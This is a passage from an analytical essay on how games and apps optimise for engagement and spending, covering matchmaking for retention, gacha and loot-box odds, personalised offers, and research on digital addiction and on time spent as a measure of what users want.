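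The model covers two practices that players resent. One is filling matches with bots, programs that pose as opponents. Bots don't quit when they lose, so a company can use them to give wins to players on losing streaks. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei report that better matchmaking cut the percentage of bots needed by 3% on the chess data. The other practice is "pay-to-win", selling advantages for money. When most players are weak, selling advantages to some of them can raise engagement by changing the mix of skill available for matchmaking. Even weak players who pay nothing are sometimes better off, though in this model that can only mean that they play for longer.

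In *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Lei said that such policies can extend play "without sacrificing overall balance". This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which the gain comes from unbalanced matches.

### A live test at NetEase

Wang, Liu and colleagues at NetEase, a Chinese games company, went beyond simulation in *EnMatch* (2024). They developed a method for team games, which have far too many possible line-ups to compare one by one. They trained one neural network to predict whether each player would start another match within 30 minutes, and a second to assemble teams that scored well on that prediction.

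In their data, quitting rates varied with a player's role as well as with recent results. After three straight losses, 8.4% of players in leading roles quit, against 6.2% of those in supporting roles. After three straight wins, 4.9% of players in leading roles quit, against 5.9% in supporting roles. Teams that mixed one strong player with two weaker ones also chatted more and gave each other more approving votes than teams of similarly skilled players. So uneven skill does not always make a match worse, at least when the gap is within a team.

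NetEase ran EnMatch for two weeks in a three-a-side basketball game and a role-playing game with fifteen-a-side battles. It compared EnMatch with several other methods, including two that aimed for fair matches. Players with EnMatch played about 13% more matches in the first game and 16% more in the second than players with the better of the two fair-match methods. This is much stronger evidence than the simulations, since real people could behave in ways the model did not predict. However, the test did not measure whether players enjoyed the matches.

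### Do people leave because they lose?

All these methods depend on knowing which results make people leave, and that seems to vary from game to game. *Match experiences affect interest* examined 42 days of server logs from Everybody's Marble, covering about six million matches and more than 262,000 players. The analysis controlled for fixed differences between players and for changes over time that affected everyone. People were more likely to leave after facing much stronger opponents, and more likely to stay after facing weaker opponents than equal ones. But frequent wins also made people more likely to leave, and the effect of consecutive losses depended on the player's level.

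In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems*, the blogger linxiagong (2025), who researched matchmaking from 2017 to 2021, described a pattern that contradicts EA's table. A sudden win after a losing streak often made players less likely to stay, presumably because people who had been chasing a win could finally stop. A system that simply followed the data would therefore keep players on losing streaks. linxiagong called this "rage retention" and expected that players would eventually quit altogether, which a longer measurement window would show. linxiagong advised developers to trust their sense of fun when it conflicts with retention data.

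Match results also explain only part of why people leave. *Motivational Profiling of League of Legends Players* cites research on team battle games, which found that most players eventually quit for reasons unrelated to the game. Matchmaking can do little to keep someone who quits because of exams or a new baby.

### Changing the difficulty

A game can also become easier or harder according to how the player is doing, for example by weakening an enemy after several failed attempts. This is called dynamic difficulty adjustment. Designers traditionally relied on rules of thumb, changing the difficulty when a player seemed bored or frustrated. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by four of the EOMM researchers and a colleague, replaced those rules with the explicit target of maximising engagement.

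One method, used by Electronic Arts (EA), represents a player's progress through a game's levels as a graph. Each point stands for a level and the number of attempts so far, and from each point the player may pass, fail and try again, or give up. The level's difficulty changes the odds of each outcome. The software sets the difficulty at each point to maximise the total time the player is expected to keep playing. Making every level easy would not achieve this, because players would soon run out of levels. When EA used the method in several of its games, engagement rose by up to 9%, with no clear effect on spending.

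### What companies are known to use

Patents and papers show what companies have thought of, but many patents never become products. EA owns a patent on dynamic difficulty. In 2017, Activision obtained a patent for matchmaking that encourages purchases, for instance by pairing a novice with an expert who uses a weapon the novice might buy. Activision said at the time that the patent was exploratory and that no game used it.

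Players have suspected more than anyone has proved. In 2020 some of them sued EA over Ultimate Team, a mode of its sports games in which people build squads from randomised packs. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, they alleged that hidden difficulty changes made their teams seem worse than they were, so that they would buy more packs. They dropped the case after EA gave them technical details and access to its engineers. In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA said the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be". This deserves more weight than an ordinary denial because the plaintiffs, who had a reason to find evidence against EA, had looked into it. But EA's statement is about difficulty and does not mention how the company picks opponents. Nobody has shown that EA uses EOMM in any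 game.

NetEase had a similar dispute over its shooter Marvel Rivals. Endless Mode's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* (2025) reports that players believed the game gave them easy wins after losing streaks and hard matches after winning streaks. The game's official account replied that it "does not use EOMM", and the studio later released a video about its matchmaking. Beebom's *Marvel Rivals matchmaking video finally answers player complaints about messy lobbies* traces some of the suspicion to a NetEase matchmaking paper from 2020. EnMatch is a stronger reason for suspicion, because it involved NetEase matching players for engagement in two live games. It makes the suspicion reasonable, but it is not evidence about Marvel Rivals.

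Players can't tell from their own results whether a game is choosing opponents to keep them playing, because matchmaking without that aim can produce the same patterns. Activision points out that if every player had an even chance of winning each match, about 3% would lose any given five in a row. Ratings that only measure skill also fall after a run of losses, which brings easier opponents and then a win. linxiagong recommends lowering a player's short-term rating sharply after several losses to correct for a bad day.

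One company, Papaya Gaming, did secretly control results in its cash tournaments for games such as Solitaire Cash. Its rival Skillz sued it for false advertising, alleging that Papaya used bots and "tailored sessions" to make people lose after winning too much and win now and then so that they stayed, according to Mondaq's *Undisclosed Use of Bots in Allegedly Skill-Based Game Leads to $420 Million*. In April 2026 a jury found that Papaya had presented its games as fair contests between humans while bots manipulated the results, according to Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*. Skillz counted more than 13 million bot participants and roughly 11 million people, GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming* reports. But Papaya had a simpler motive than engagement, because it did not have to pay out prizes that its bots won.

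### If the player enjoys it more

Suppose Ana's easy win cheers her up and gives her a better evening than a fair match would have. It isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her, especially if she only wanted to relax. Parents let children win at draughts, and game designers have long tuned monsters so that players just about survive.

Ana may have wanted something else. People who play ranked games want to know how good they are, and a win means less if the company picked the opponent because the player needed a win. Golf handicaps also help weaker players win, but everybody knows about them and takes them into account. Ana's pleasure may depend on a false belief about what she has achieved. A studio could test this by telling players that it will look for an easier match after three losses. Players have little to complain about if they still enjoy the win just as much. If the pleasure disappears,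 the studio was giving them a false sense of achievement. Players in a cash tournament have a clearer complaint, because they paid to enter a genuine contest and didn't get one.

Cal has the stronger complaint. He had won twice and was fairly likely to stay, so the system gave him an opponent who would probably beat him. The company used his match to keep Ana playing, and it can't claim that he enjoyed the evening more as a result. Matchmaking for engagement raises this problem whenever it sets up one player to lose so that another will stay. Adjusting the difficulty of a monster doesn't, because no other person has to lose.

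## How do random rewards and tailored offers lead players to spend?

Matchmaking can keep people in a free game, but the company also needs some of them to pay. Many games sell random rewards. A loot box is a purchase or reward whose contents depend on chance. "Gacha", named after Japanese capsule-toy machines, works the same way, usually as a series of draws for a particular character or weapon. A survey cited in *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2022) found loot boxes in about 60% of the leading mobile games. For console and PC games, *Better than industry self-regulation* gives two very different estimates. Europe's age-rating body estimated that 2–3% of all games had loot boxes, while academics estimated 36% for the most-played games on the PC store Steam.

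### From pigeons to loot boxes

The usual explanation for why people keep buying comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards affect animals' behaviour. A pigeon that gets food after every fiftieth peck will peck fast but rest after each meal, because the next one is a long way off. If the number of pecks varies unpredictably around fifty, the pauses disappear, since any peck might bring food. Skinner's pigeons kept this up for hours, at up to five pecks a second. This pattern of rewards is called a variable-ratio schedule, and the behaviour it produces also fades slowly once the food stops. In 1953 Skinner gave slot machines as an example. He thought a gambler's overall loss had almost no effect on the behaviour, because the result of each bet influences the next one more directly than the running total does.

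Knapp (1997) points out in *Behaviorism and Public Policy* that slot machines don't quite fit the definition. In Skinner's laboratory version, the chance of a reward rises with each unrewarded try. Slot machines and plain loot boxes offer the same chance every time, which psychologists call a random-ratio schedule. A gacha game that guarantees the prize after a certain number of draws is closer to Skinner's version, because each failure brings the prize nearer, and players can count how many draws they have left.

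Some evidence suggests that loot boxes affect people in a similar way to slot machines. Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019), in *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, showed 47 players of the shooting game Overwatch 49 videos of loot boxes opening. On a scale of 0 to 100, the players rated their urge to open another box at 44 after boxes with the rarest items and 25 after boxes with the most ordinary ones. Slot-machine players also feel more urge to continue after a win. But the Overwatch players watched somebody else's boxes and paid nothing, so the experiment measured their urge to open boxes, not their spending. In another experiment, *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, brief exposure to such rewards did not lead people to take more risks afterwards.

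The evidence is limited even for gambling. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites research in which frequent gamblers took longer than occasional ones to give up when the wins stopped, though the same researchers called the evidence on this sparse. The difference may arise because frequent gambling makes people persistent or because persistent people gamble more.

Players also differ from pigeons in important ways. A pigeon will want food again tomorrow, but a player who has drawn the character they wanted has little reason to draw again until the company releases another. Players can read the odds where companies publish them, and a draw costs them money as well as effort. Not every variable-ratio schedule is harmful. Skinner thought they explained the patience of fishermen and his own devotion to research. He objected to gambling because it committed people to "repetitious,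 stultifying behavior" that did them no good.

### What a 1% chance costs

Suppose a draw costs $2 and has a 1% chance of giving the prize. On average, players need 1/0.01 = 100 draws, which cost $200. The chance of still not having the prize after $n$ draws is

$$0.99^n$$

Half of players get the prize within 69 draws, for $138 or less. About 37% still don't have it after 100 draws, and one in ten needs more than 229, which cost $458. Failed draws don't improve the odds. Someone who has already spent $400 still needs to spend another $200 on average to get the prize, the same as someone who has just started, but stopping may feel like wasting the $400.

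Now suppose the game guarantees the prize on the 90th draw. Players call this a "pity" system. The average number of draws becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{89} 0.99^k = \frac{1 - 0.99^{90}}{0.01} \approx 59.5$$

| | No guarantee | Prize guaranteed on 90th draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $200 | $119 |
| One player in ten pays more than | $458 | nobody pays more than $180 |
| Players who pay $180 or more | 41% | 41% |

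The guarantee only helps the 41% of players who don't win earlier. They all pay $180, whereas without it they would pay $180 or more to win.

A company that adds a guarantee seems to be giving money away, but Gan shows how it can raise profits. His model uses prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks, in which they give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. A common formula for the weight a person gives to a probability $p$ is

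$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With Gan's value of 0.65 for $\gamma$, a 1% chance gets a weight of 4.7%. Leaving aside the extra weight that people put on losses, a player who values the prize at $50 values the chance at 0.047 × $50 = $2.35, so she pays $2 for it. If she fails, she faces the same choice again and makes it the same way, each time meaning to try just once more. On average, she will spend $200 to get a prize she values at $50.

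Gan calls this buyer naive, and proves that the most profitable box to sell her has constant odds and no guarantee. A more sophisticated buyer knows that she won't stop after one draw, so she considers the whole run of draws before she starts. She gives too much weight to the small chance of paying $500 or more, which may put her off altogether. A guarantee removes that chance, so it limits what unlucky players lose and also brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

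In 2016, the Japanese game Granblue Fantasy introduced the pity system, which guarantees players an item after a set number of failed draws. Many other games copied it. In Gan's example from Genshin Impact, which took in $3 billion in its first year, each draw costs $2 and has a 0.6% chance of giving the item, with a guarantee after 90 failures. If the odds stay at 0.6% throughout, 58% of players who keep drawing will need the guarantee. Gan describes two idealised types of buyer, and real players are presumably a mixture.

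Some games use "complete gacha", in which players must collect a whole set of random items to get the main reward. If a set has five items and each has a 1% chance per draw, collecting all five takes about 228 draws on average, or $457. The last item alone takes an average of 100 draws, because by then only 1% of draws produce something the player needs. Players who already have four of the five items are reluctant to give up. Many Japanese companies have agreed to restrict the practice, but *Playing to Pay* (2025) found a few examples in South Korean mobile games.

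### Coins, streaks and deadlines

Games often price draws and costumes in coins or gems, which players buy with real money. Suppose a game sells packs of 1,100 coins for $10 and a costume costs 1,200 coins. A player who wants the costume has to buy two packs for $20, which leaves her with 1,000 coins. The costume costs her about $11 if she uses those coins later and $20 if she never does, but neither figure appears in the shop. The leftover coins also make the next purchase feel partly paid for. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, reports that the European Commission proposed in November that games show a real-money price, calculated without bulk discounts, beside anything sold for coins.

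Daily rewards and streaks reward players for logging in, often with a bigger bonus for consecutive days. They are free, but a player who misses a day loses that day's reward or breaks the streak, and each visit is another chance to show the player an offer. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that players often compare these rewards to chores but collect them anyway.

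A season pass, or battle pass, reverses the usual order by having players pay before they play. They pay once, often about the price of a few draws, and then unlock items by playing over the following weeks. Anyone who stops early loses items they feel they have already bought, so having paid gives them a reason to keep playing. An advantage over loot boxes is that buyers can see what they will get.

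Limited-time offers remove the option of waiting. A player who might have saved free coins for three months to buy a character has to pay if the character leaves the shop on Sunday. Deadlines and random draws are especially effective together, because the player can't know in advance how much it will cost to win in time. Meschik and colleagues acknowledge that some people enjoy the excitement of a short event. They also cite research in which players spent more when their friends bought things often.

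Other games charge players to skip obstacles the designers added, such as an eight-hour wait for a building to be finished. *Spender's Game* reports that when Petrovskaya and Zendle asked players about unfair ways of making money in games, the 1,104 who answered described 35 techniques.

### Who sees which offer

Few players pay, so companies try to predict early which ones will. *Collaborative-Enhanced Prediction of Spending on Newly Downloaded Mobile Games under Consumption Uncertainty* (2024) describes a model that predicts how much a user will spend over 30 days on a game they have just downloaded. The model uses patterns across users and games, so a user's spending on one game can inform the prediction for another they have barely opened.

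Other models focus on people who already spend heavily, whom the industry calls "whales", a term from casinos. *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* (2019) used daily records of playtime, progress and purchases from about 6,000 top spenders in Age of Ishtaria, a Japanese card game. The researchers set the threshold for inclusion so that this group supplied at least half of the game's revenue. They chose online games because in them "actions can be actively performed on the players".

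The best-documented example of such an action comes from NetEase, the company that tested EnMatch. Its mobile romance game Love is Justice sometimes shows players a pop-up offering a discounted bundle of items, and these bundles bring in more than 65% of the game's revenue. *Personalized Bundle Recommendation in Online Games* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that picks the bundle. The system builds a network linking players to the items and bundles they have bought, and each bundle to the items in it. A neural network passes information along these links to score bundles for each player, based on what they have bought before and what people with similar purchases went on to buy. Training pushes the scores of bundles a player bought above those of bundles they didn't.

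Compared with the previous method, the system raised the rate at which players bought bundles by more than 60% and the value of sales by more than 15%. Since sales value grew much less than purchases, the average purchase was probably smaller. NetEase had used the system in the live game for over a year. Some players may well have been glad of offers that suited them, but the model is trained only on what people buy, so its training doesn't distinguish purchases they later regret from ones they continue to enjoy.

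Deng and colleagues describe choosing among existing bundles, which is different from charging two people different prices for the same thing. Meschik and colleagues list patents on methods for setting prices according to a player's past spending or changing the odds in a loot box, but say it is hard to verify whether these methods are used. Personal pricing would be difficult to notice from inside a game because a player sees only one price and one set of results. There is good public evidence that companies predict spending and tailor offers, but very little about whether they tailor prices or odds.

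### Who pays

Mobile games vary widely in how much they depend on big spenders. In *The Many Faces of Monetisation*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players in 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. In some games, everyone who paid spent similar amounts. In the most unequal group of games, 1% of payers supplied about 38% of the revenue. In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each.

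That most unequal group made up just under 12% of the games, according to Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*. Nearly half of the players bought things in the two most equal groups, but those groups took less than 10% of the money. So not all mobile games depend on whales, though most of the money goes to games where spending is fairly concentrated.

Published percentages can be hard to compare because some count all players and others count only those who pay. The figure in Pocket Gamer's *Half of in-game revenue generated by just 0.15% of players* counts all players. Fewer than 2% of them had paid anything that month, so the 0.15% were the top tenth of payers. Spending is also concentrated among a few users when all the apps on a person's phone are counted. In *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (2017), which covered 776 million purchases, 1% of users accounted for 59% of the money spent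 inside apps.

These records don't show whether the big spenders could afford what they spent. Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the past year. The top tenth of payers accounted for 61.4% of the spending. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody spends the same and close to 1 when one person spends everything, was 0.854. The heavy spenders averaged about €1,005 a year, or €84 a month, whereas half of the payers who described their finances had €50 a month or less to spend on anything. The heavy spenders' families were no better off than those of the other payers. The heavy spenders were also more likely to screen positive for gaming disorder, at 14.1% against 4.2%.

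### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems, a modest link that researchers have found repeatedly. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 players and found an effect size, $\eta^2$, of 0.054, meaning that about 5% of the variation in one measure went along with the other. For other purchases in games, the figure was only 0.004. The players knew what the survey was about, so people with strong feelings about loot boxes may have been keener to answer. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, repeated the survey with 1,172 players who did not know its purpose, and got 0.051. A later meta-analysis of many studies found a correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variation.

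The link between loot boxes and gambling could arise in several ways. Loot boxes may accustom people to gambling, or people who already gamble may like loot boxes because they are familiar. A separate personal trait could also lead to both. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a survey of 1,495 loot-box buyers and 1,223 players who bought other things, linked risky loot box use to both impulsivity and problem gambling.

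Following people over time can show which behaviour came first. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, recruited players aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia and contacted them again after six months. Of the 54 non-gamblers who answered both times, seven had started gambling. Each doubling of loot-box spending went with 31% higher odds of starting, but with only seven people this could easily have been chance ($p = 0.118$). Loot-box spending also predicted how much money people later gambled ($p = 0.005$). Spending on non-random items did not predict this amount once the analysis took loot boxes into account, which suggests that a general willingness to spend is not the whole explanation.

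Palmer and colleagues then combined their data with results from an earlier, larger study by two of them. The combined estimate was 27% higher odds per doubling, with moderate statistical support. Much of that support comes from the earlier study, so it is not independent confirmation. Some people counted as starting to gamble may have been returning to it, because 35 of the 83 who said at the outset that they did not currently gamble had gambled before. A separate study of Spanish adolescents, which Palmer and colleagues cite, also found that loot-box use came before more online gambling. Even so, an impulsive person might buy loot boxes at 19 and start betting at 20 without the loot boxes having caused the betting.

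Observing what happens when a game changes is a better test of cause. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* cites research in which spending fell after a game removed its loot boxes. This is evidence that loot boxes lead people to spend, but it doesn't show whether they lead them to gamble elsewhere. Researchers have studied gacha draws less than other loot boxes, particularly among adolescents, according to *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*.

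The direction of causation matters less for policy because Zendle and Cairns saw reason for concern either way. If loot boxes create gambling problems, they do harm that would not otherwise exist. If they attract people who already have such problems, companies are earning extra money from customers who find it hard to stop.

### Who pays for free play

The industry defends these methods by arguing that almost everybody plays for free. Typically, well under 10% of players buy anything, according to *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (2022), and advertising brings in money from some of the rest. A teenager with no money can play the same game as a lawyer whose $100 a month pays for the servers and new levels. An entrance fee would shut the teenager out. The lawyer also benefits from the teenager playing, because online players need opponents.

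A game can have few buyers without treating its other players badly. *Pay to (Not) Play* (2023) models games that make players wait and sell them the right to skip the wait. It assumes that people value an achievement more when it seems hard to get. Cheap skips would then reduce the achievement's value for everyone, while expensive ones would preserve it and still earn money from a few heavy spenders. Under those assumptions, a game can have high revenue, contented players and very few buyers. The model shows that this is possible, but not that any particular game has achieved it.

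How good the argument is depends on who the big spenders are. Nobody need worry much about the lawyer. In the Austrian survey, pupils who screened positive for a gambling problem were 3.9% of payers and made 14.7% of the purchases by value. So most of the money came from other pupils, but those with a probable gambling problem paid nearly four times their share. (Only the 103 pupils who had gambled for money answered those questions, so the figures are rough.)

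Even without random rewards, spending by some players can keep a game free for others. Meschik and colleagues note that Brawl Stars and Overwatch 2 no longer sell loot boxes, and people can still play both for free.

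## Does time spent show what users want?

People choose whether to open Instagram or queue for another match, and they can stop at any moment. Someone who stays for an hour gives up whatever else she could have done with that time. The main argument for relying on revealed preference is that choosing means giving something up, while answering a survey doesn't. A man who says he loves opera but never goes probably doesn't love it very much. If the same reasoning holds for feeds and games, a company that gets people to spend more time is giving them more of what they want.

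### What personalised ranking is worth

Ranking by predicted response can also be worth money to people. Researchers have measured this mostly in online shops, where they can use prices to estimate the benefit. They measure consumer surplus, the most a buyer would have paid for something minus its price. A shopper who would pay $90 for a lamp and gets it for $60 has a surplus of $30. If a better ranking leads her to another $60 lamp that she would have paid $100 for, the ranking was worth $10 to her.

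Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used an experiment in which a large online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and others the same list of bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. That alone would show only higher engagement, so the researchers fitted a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus and infer the retailer's aims from its rankings. The algorithm gave some weight to profitable products, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. The researchers suggest that serving shoppers well may be profitable in the long run because it keeps them coming back.

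Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report a similar experiment covering 9 million shoppers over two years at Wayfair, a furniture retailer where Zuber works. People who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. The fall in returns is especially good evidence because people decide whether to return a sofa after having it at home, when they have had more time to judge their original choice.

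Users can't return an evening of videos as they could a product, so the company has a full record of what they chose to watch but very little record of whether they later thought it was worthwhile. Shoppers also compare products and pay for them, whereas deciding to watch one more clip takes about a second and costs no money. Engagement also doesn't always reflect the user's own tastes. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommender systems in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what other people would see.

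### Likes, autoplay and notifications

Likes are one reason people keep posting. Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people to see whether likes work on them roughly as food worked on Skinner's pigeons. In the simplest reward-learning models, a person has a running estimate $\bar{R}$ of how much reward to expect and corrects it after each new reward $r$:

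$$\bar{R} \leftarrow \bar{R} + \alpha\,(r - \bar{R})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. With $\alpha = 0.2$, someone who expects 10 likes and gets 30 will expect 14 next time. The more likes people expect, the more they miss by waiting, so they should post again sooner. Lindström and colleagues found that the timing of real posts fitted this pattern, allowing for the effort of posting. Their online experiment with 176 people confirmed that likes can cause this change in behaviour.

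People also learn from rewards they are happy to pursue. A comedian who keeps the jokes that get laughs is learning this way, and few people would say her audience is exploiting her. Reward learning explains how a product can increase a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the person wants to do more of it.

Other features work by removing decisions. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where people once had to choose to load more. A notification prompts a visit that the user may not have planned. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) studied 76 Netflix users in the United States and found that turning autoplay off reduced both their daily viewing and the length of their sessions.

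A viewer who had decided to watch three episodes could easily have pressed a button twice to continue, so some of the viewing seems to have happened only because viewers didn't have to choose it. They may still have wanted it, since even a little effort can put people off things they value, such as sending a birthday card. Evidence that people choose to watch less when they decide in advance would better show that they didn't want the extra viewing.

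### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment to get that evidence. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something now makes people use it more later. A self-control problem means that people use something more than they planned to. A habit can be harmless or even good, as when practising the piano makes the next hour of practice more rewarding. But if people also lack self-control, each unplanned evening on the phone makes another more likely.

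In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. The participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned them to treatments and followed them for about three months.

To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction lasted without the money, as one would expect if use is partly a habit.

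To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Although participants weren't paid to use the tool, 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People would pay for such limits only if they expected to use their apps more than they planned to.

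Allcott and colleagues then used these results to estimate a model of how people choose to spend time on the apps. In the model, self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the reduction that the limits achieved. The model estimates how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems, whereas the limits only partly corrected those problems, and some participants could override their limits immediately.

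Self-control problems affected some participants much more than others, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the study, 42% of participants said they did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

In a later policy paper (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*), the researchers list several limitations. The surveys guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, so the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants were not typical of American adults, although adjusting for demographics makes the estimate larger. None were under 18. The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms, so the figure could be quite different today.

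The same paper gives some support for using time spent as a measure of what users want. It estimates that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across 254 million American users. Estimates of the total consumer surplus from a single platform are larger, from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. People can use an app more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. Experiments in which people give up an app altogether test more directly how much they get out of it.

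Consistent with this, the paid participants gave up nearly an hour a day for $2.50 an hour, so that hour can't have been worth much to them, but they kept almost an hour and a half. Time spent may therefore be good evidence that people want an app but poor evidence that they want the last hour of it. A/B tests mostly measure small changes around the amount people already use, and if a change adds five minutes a day, those are likely to be the minutes users value least.

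People may also use an app more than they want to without any lapse of self-control. A student may stay on an app only because her friends are there. She and her friends might all prefer that none of them used it, but anyone who left alone would miss out. Allcott and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. They add that one person's overuse could draw in others by making the app more attractive and staying off it less attractive.

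### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to show when time spent misleads a company about what its users want. They generously assume that the company cares only about its users' welfare, not advertising, and that its only difficulty is inferring what users want from what they do. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away.

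In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While it is still interested, it gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each item. After each item, it stays interested with probability $q$, so on average it wants $1/(1-q)$ items. For each item viewed, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

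The impulsive self responds only to the current item. Each item appeals to it with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self gets a chance to leave only when an item does not.

A session therefore begins with the items that the reflective self wants, each worth $\bar{v} - W$ on balance. Once its interest has run out, the user has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. That takes $p/(1-p)$ extra items on average, and each costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected length of the session is

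$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and its expected net value to the reflective self is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. When $p$ is zero, users who stay interested longer have longer sessions and are happier, so the company can safely use session length to judge how happy users are. But a higher $p$ lengthens the session and lowers its value.

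#### Two tests with the same result

For example, a woman might watch one-minute clips in bed. If a minute of sleep is worth 1 to her and a clip she is interested in is worth 3, each of those clips gives her a net gain of 2. On a typical night she wants ten clips ($q = 0.9$). Half of all clips appeal to her impulsive self ($p = 0.5$), so she watches one more, which gives her nothing and loses her a minute of sleep. Her session lasts 11 clips and is worth $10 \times 2 - 1 = 19$.

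The company now tests two changes. Autoplay gives her fewer moments to decide and raises $p$ to 0.9. A more varied selection of clips holds her interest for longer and raises $q$ to about 0.944.

| | Clips she wants | Extra clips | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| With autoplay | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| With a more varied selection | 18 | 1 | 19 | 35 |

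The varied selection and autoplay each lengthen her sessions by 73%. The varied selection nearly doubles the value she gets from them, while autoplay cuts it by 42%. If the company measures only session length, the two tests look the same and it will adopt both changes.

If the company keeps making the clips harder to leave, her sessions reach 29 clips at $p = 0.95$ and are worth 1 to her. If $p$ rises slightly further, a visit is worth less than nothing, and she stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

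The things that make a clip hard to resist may also make it better, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose the value of a clip is $3 + p$, so that the most moreish clips are worth nearly 4. The woman is then best off at $p \approx 0.68$, where her sessions last about 12 clips and are worth 24.7 to her, compared with only 20 if the clips had no moreishness. Engagement peaks at a much higher value, $p \approx 0.97$, where her sessions last about 40 clips and are worth nothing to her. A company that started with dull clips and adjusted them to raise engagement could benefit her for some time. It would then pass the point that is best for her, and its session data would not show this.

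#### When more engagement means less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, then either it is more moreish or it holds her interest for longer while giving less value per item.

Low value per item can leave users worse off even when they don't act impulsively. Someone fixing a tap might need two short videos, each worth 10 to him, for a net value of $2 \times (10 - 1) = 18$. A series that spreads the same repair over twelve videos, each worth 2, gives him $12 \times (2 - 1) = 12$. He watches six times as many videos but gets a third less net value. The search bug at Bing had much the same effect.

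The model also shows when engagement is a safe guide. Suppose $p$ is never above some small number $\alpha$, and the average value of every kind of content is within $\beta$ of a typical value $v_0$. Then choosing content by engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[T_S] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T_S$ is the session length with the content that is best for her. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, a typical value of 3 and sessions of ten items, she loses at most 2.3 out of roughly 20. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the possible loss is about 30, which is more than the whole session is worth, so the guarantee means nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the safe kind of content to salad and the other kind to junk food. A host can keep refilling the salad bowl without asking anyone.

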